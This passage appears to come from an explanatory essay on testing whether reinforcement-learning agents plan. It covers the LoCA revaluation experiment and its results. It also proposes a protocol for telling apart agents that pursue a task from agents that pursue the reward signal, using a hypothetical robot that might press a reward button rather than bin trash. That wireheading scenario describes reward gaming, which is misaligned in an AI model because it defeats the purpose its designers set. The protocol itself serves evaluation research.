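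One remedy is to change which screen each option usually leads to. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task that occasionally reverses these pairings. After a reversal, a win on screen 2 is a reason to choose A, so the old response of choosing B fails. A planner that has noticed the reversal can still work out the right choice.

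### Local Change Adaptation

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned the idea into an experiment for artificial agents, which they called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. It needs an environment with two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, far apart from each other. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Train the agent everywhere, with a reward of 4 for reaching T1, 2 for reaching T2 and 0 for anything else. Continue until whatever it learns has settled.
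2. Cut T1's reward to 1 and train the agent only in the area around T1. A one-way boundary keeps it from leaving, so it sees the new reward but gets no new experience of anywhere else.
3. Let the agent train everywhere again. At regular intervals, pause its learning, start it about halfway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

In the gridworld, future rewards lose 3% of their value with each step of delay, so it is worth travelling up to 22 extra steps for a reward of 4 instead of 2. An agent trained in the first stage therefore goes to T1 from most of the grid. After the cut, T2's reward is twice T1's, so the agent should go to T2 from most places, including many that it hasn't visited since the change.

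The LoCA regret measures how much extra training the agent needs in the third stage. Each evaluation adds the proportion of failed attempts multiplied by the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that goes to T2 from the start scores 0, while one that fails every attempt for 10,000 steps and then always succeeds scores 10,000.

| Environment | Method | Regret (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
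| Gridworld | Full planning after every step | 0 |
| Gridworld | World model, one value update per step | 1.72 |
| Gridworld | Sarsa | 14.92 |
| Gridworld | Q-learning | 39.52 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best setting | 2.24 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, worst reported setting | 6.12 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa | 7.30 |

Sarsa is a model-free method like Q-learning, but it learns the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best action available. The full planner scored 0 even when van Seijen and colleagues made its model learn ten times more slowly, because it still had enough time near T1 to learn the new reward. Model-free methods needed new experience before rewards could affect their choices.

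In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. T1 is at the top, and T2 is at the bottom with the car almost stationary. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but did not switch immediately, perhaps because its search was too short. The journey to either end takes roughly 80 to 120 steps, while MuZero's 50 simulations could extend at most 50 steps ahead. From the starting area, its search usually could not reach T1 or T2, so the choice depended on a value function that still reflected the old reward. Running 100 simulations made little difference, but a search tree that tries several branches will rarely be 100 steps deep.

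PlaNet, which searches without a value function, never learned Mountain Car, so its failure there doesn't show whether it would have adapted to the changed reward.

### Four reasons why a planner can fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the experiment. They confined training to the area around T1 but evaluated agents from all over the environment, and asked only whether the agents came close to the best possible behaviour. They argued that once an agent can move freely, ordinary learning also helps it adapt, so the time it takes to adapt is a poor measure of planning. We therefore shouldn't conclude from MuZero's 2.24 and Sarsa's 7.30 that MuZero plans about three times as much.

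They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer, on a simulated arm with two joints. The arm had to hold its tip on one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task, but neither switched to T2 after the change. Experiments with simpler agents helped to identify four causes of failure:

- The program updates values only for the state the agent is in. During confinement, values near T1 change while those elsewhere stay out of date. An almost identical program that updated randomly chosen states passed. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result.
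- The world model assumes the agent's old behaviour. A model that predicts where the agent will be in two steps, given only its next action, has to guess the action after that. If the agent always used to head for T1, the prediction still assumes that it will.
- Old experience contradicts the new. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from a large store of past experience, called a replay buffer, that still contains many visits to T1 with a reward of 4.
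- The network forgets. If the evaluator clears the old experience, the model learns the new reward at T1 but loses its predictions for T2 and the rest of the environment.

The last two causes are hard to fix together, because keeping old data preserves the wrong reward at T1 while deleting it erases the right reward at T2. Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a modified form of Dyna that used a simpler, linear model instead of a neural network. This version passed the test, but the neural network version failed.

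An agent's total reward can be misleading here. In the gridworld, Sarsa earned more during confinement than two programs that used world models. It kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An evaluator should record where the agent goes as well as what it earns.

### Repairs, and tests of newer agents

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed only which memories the agent discards. When new experience comes in, their program deletes the oldest experience from the same neighbourhood and leaves the rest alone. PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted. DreamerV2's reward predictions show why:

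| Replay buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (truly 1) | Predicted reward at T2 (truly 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About 2.5 | Remembered |
| Small | About 1 | Forgotten |
| With local forgetting | About 1 | Remembered |

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model itself. The program groups states by their reward and gives each group its own reward predictor, which in practice meant one for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. When a reward doesn't fit a group's predictor, the program clears that group's old data and retrains only that predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted faster with this method than with local forgetting. The method also worked when rewards were noisy and when the ground around T1 became slippery. Grouping states by reward suits LoCA well, though, and the states in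 a house may not divide so neatly.

Studies of newer agents have mostly changed the environment's dynamics rather than its reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) retrained robots that have world models. A scale-model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to reality, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in its handling. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work.

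*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) closed a gate on an agent's usual route through a maze. A frozen agent kept to the old route and failed, while one that could update its model recovered once it saw the closed gate, and did so sooner when it could see further. A revaluation test must likewise ensure that the agent has observed the change in reward.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the LoCA results that having a world model, and even searching it, doesn't guarantee that an agent can revise one part of its knowledge and keep the rest. The paper also cites a comparison in which DreamerV3 substantially forgot earlier Atari games. DreamerV3 may therefore share DreamerV2's problem with forgetting, but the comparison didn't test whether DreamerV3 can respond to a local change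 of reward.

### How a result can mislead

The large replay buffer case shows how a true planner can fail. If the planner's reward model predicts 2.5 for T1 and 2 for T2, a search for the highest predicted reward should recommend going to T1. The agent fails because its prediction is wrong, and the exception for explicit planners still covers it. An evaluator who can read the reward model should check it before interpreting the agent's behaviour.

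Reviewers raised related doubts in NeurIPS's published reviews of the original experiment, *The LoCA Regret* (2020). One pointed out that a planner might adapt slowly just because its model learns in small steps, which may be necessary when outcomes are very random. The same reviewer suggested that a model-free agent that memorises sequences of actions and their rewards might adapt quickly.

An agent can also pass without searching when it acts. While the evaluator keeps them near T1, Dyna and Dreamer can practise in imagination with a corrected reward model, and this changes their policy or value function for places they haven't revisited. They pass because of this training, so passing doesn't qualify Dreamer's actor for the exception. To distinguish such agents from PlaNet, an evaluator has to stop the imagined practice between the reward change and the test.

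A recurrent policy can pass this test by using a learned rule. Suppose its training included many episodes in which the reward at T1 was sometimes 4 and sometimes 1. If it receives its rewards as input, it could learn to go to T2 whenever it has just received 1 at T1, much as the network in the bandit example learned to switch arms. A change unlike any in its training would be a better test, because the network would have no learned response to it.

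Passing the test shows that an agent responds to changed reward, but not whether it pursues the task or the signal. Suppose the trash robot can use a red can with a reward of 4 or a blue can with a reward of 2. We keep it near the red can, cut that can's reward to 1, and then release it elsewhere in the building. If it goes to the blue can, it passes, but it might have learned either the task model or the signal model.

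| Option | Task model predicts | Signal model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red can, after the cut | 1 | 1 |
| Blue can | 2 | 2 |
| Blue can, with the reward cable unplugged | 2 | 0 |
| Button that sends a reward of 2, with no trash binned | 0 | 2 |

Both models rank the blue can above the red one, so a planner using either would pass. They differ only on the bottom two rows.

### Separating the signal from the task

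We therefore need a separation test, in which the agent chooses between doing the task without receiving the signal and receiving the signal without doing the task. The robot can either go for the blue can with the cable unplugged, or press the button. If it reliably chooses the button, it is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

The robot has to know what the cable and button do, but teaching it this can change its goal. If it watches someone press the button and receives a reward with no trash binned, further training could turn a task planner into a signal planner, in which case the test would have created the preference it was meant to detect.

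A method from *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) suggests a way around this. It adapts DreamerV3 to changed conditions by updating only the part of the world model that predicts what happens next and freezing the rest, including the reward predictor. An evaluator could do the same to teach the robot that pressing the button raises a number on a display, without training its reward model on that event. If the frozen reward model scores the imagined display highly, it had already learned to value the signal, or at least something that looks like it. The method works only if the robot's existing representation can capture the display and the cable.

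For language models, the invented documents serve a similar purpose by changing what the model believes about graders and users, without rewarding it for following either.

A single choice can be an accident, so the evaluator should score many choices. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Elo scores to summarise which objects agents preferred in situations outside their training, then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. The preferences were coherent, and agents pursued some features of their training goals more than others.

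The robot could choose between four options, two at a time, in the same way. Suppose trash with the signal scores 1,200, trash alone 1,150, the signal alone 850 and the option with neither 800. Options with trash then average 350 points more than options without it, while the signal adds only 50, so this robot cares mainly about trash.

The evaluator should also raise the button's reward gradually, because a test with only one pulse of reward would miss a weak wireheading drive.

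*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* also found that features an agent already valued made it harder for new ones to gain value. This resembles the blocking in Byrnes's candy example. Reversing two stages of training could significantly change an agent's final preferences, so two robots that received the same rewards in different orders may need separate tests.

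### A combined protocol

The following protocol combines the two tests. It assumes that the evaluator can copy the agent, freeze parts of it and run it in a simulator, where pressing the button does no harm.

1. Check ability. Confirm that the trained agent can reach both cans and normally chooses the better one. If it can't, its later choices will be impossible to interpret.

2. Change the reward locally. Keep a copy of the agent near the red can and cut that can's reward from 4 to 1. Update the reward model, but freeze the policy and value function. Otherwise, training near one can might alter behaviour elsewhere through shared weights.

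3. Read the predictions. The reward model should now give about 1 for the red can and 2 for the blue one. If it doesn't, correct the stale or forgotten data and repeat the previous step. Some agents have no reward model to read.

4. Test elsewhere. Start the copy in another part of the building and record its choices without further learning or reward. If it searches, try a longer search as well, in case the cans were out of reach. If it is recurrent, let it keep its memory of the new reward, then repeat the test with that memory erased.

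5. Allow imagined practice. If the agent has a world model and hasn't switched, unfreeze its policy and value function, let them train in imagination, and test it again.

6. Separate the signal from the task. Take a fresh copy, freeze its reward model, and teach its world model how the cable and button work. Check that it predicts both correctly. Then offer the choice many times, swap the positions of the options, and raise the button's reward.

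7. Intervene on the prediction. Inside another copy, exchange the rewards predicted for the two cans and change nothing else. If the agent's choice reverses, the choice depends on predicted reward. Meinert and colleagues recommend interventions of this kind because behaviour alone can't show how an agent computes its predictions.

| Revaluation result | Chooses the task without the signal | Chooses the signal without the task |
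|---|---|---|
| Switches before imagined practice | Probably plans for reward from the task | Probably plans for the signal |
| Switches only after imagined practice | Policy or values trained in imagination to do the task | Policy or values trained in imagination to get the signal |
| Does not switch | Probably a habit of doing the task | Probably a habit of getting the signal |

Every agent in the last column is a reward optimizer if it reliably makes that choice, even out of habit. The top row includes "probably" because a learned rule can imitate planning, and the bottom row does because a search that relies on an outdated value function can look like a habit. For agents with a reward model, the intervention in step 7 can help resolve the doubt about the top row, and the longer search in step 4 can help with the bottom row.
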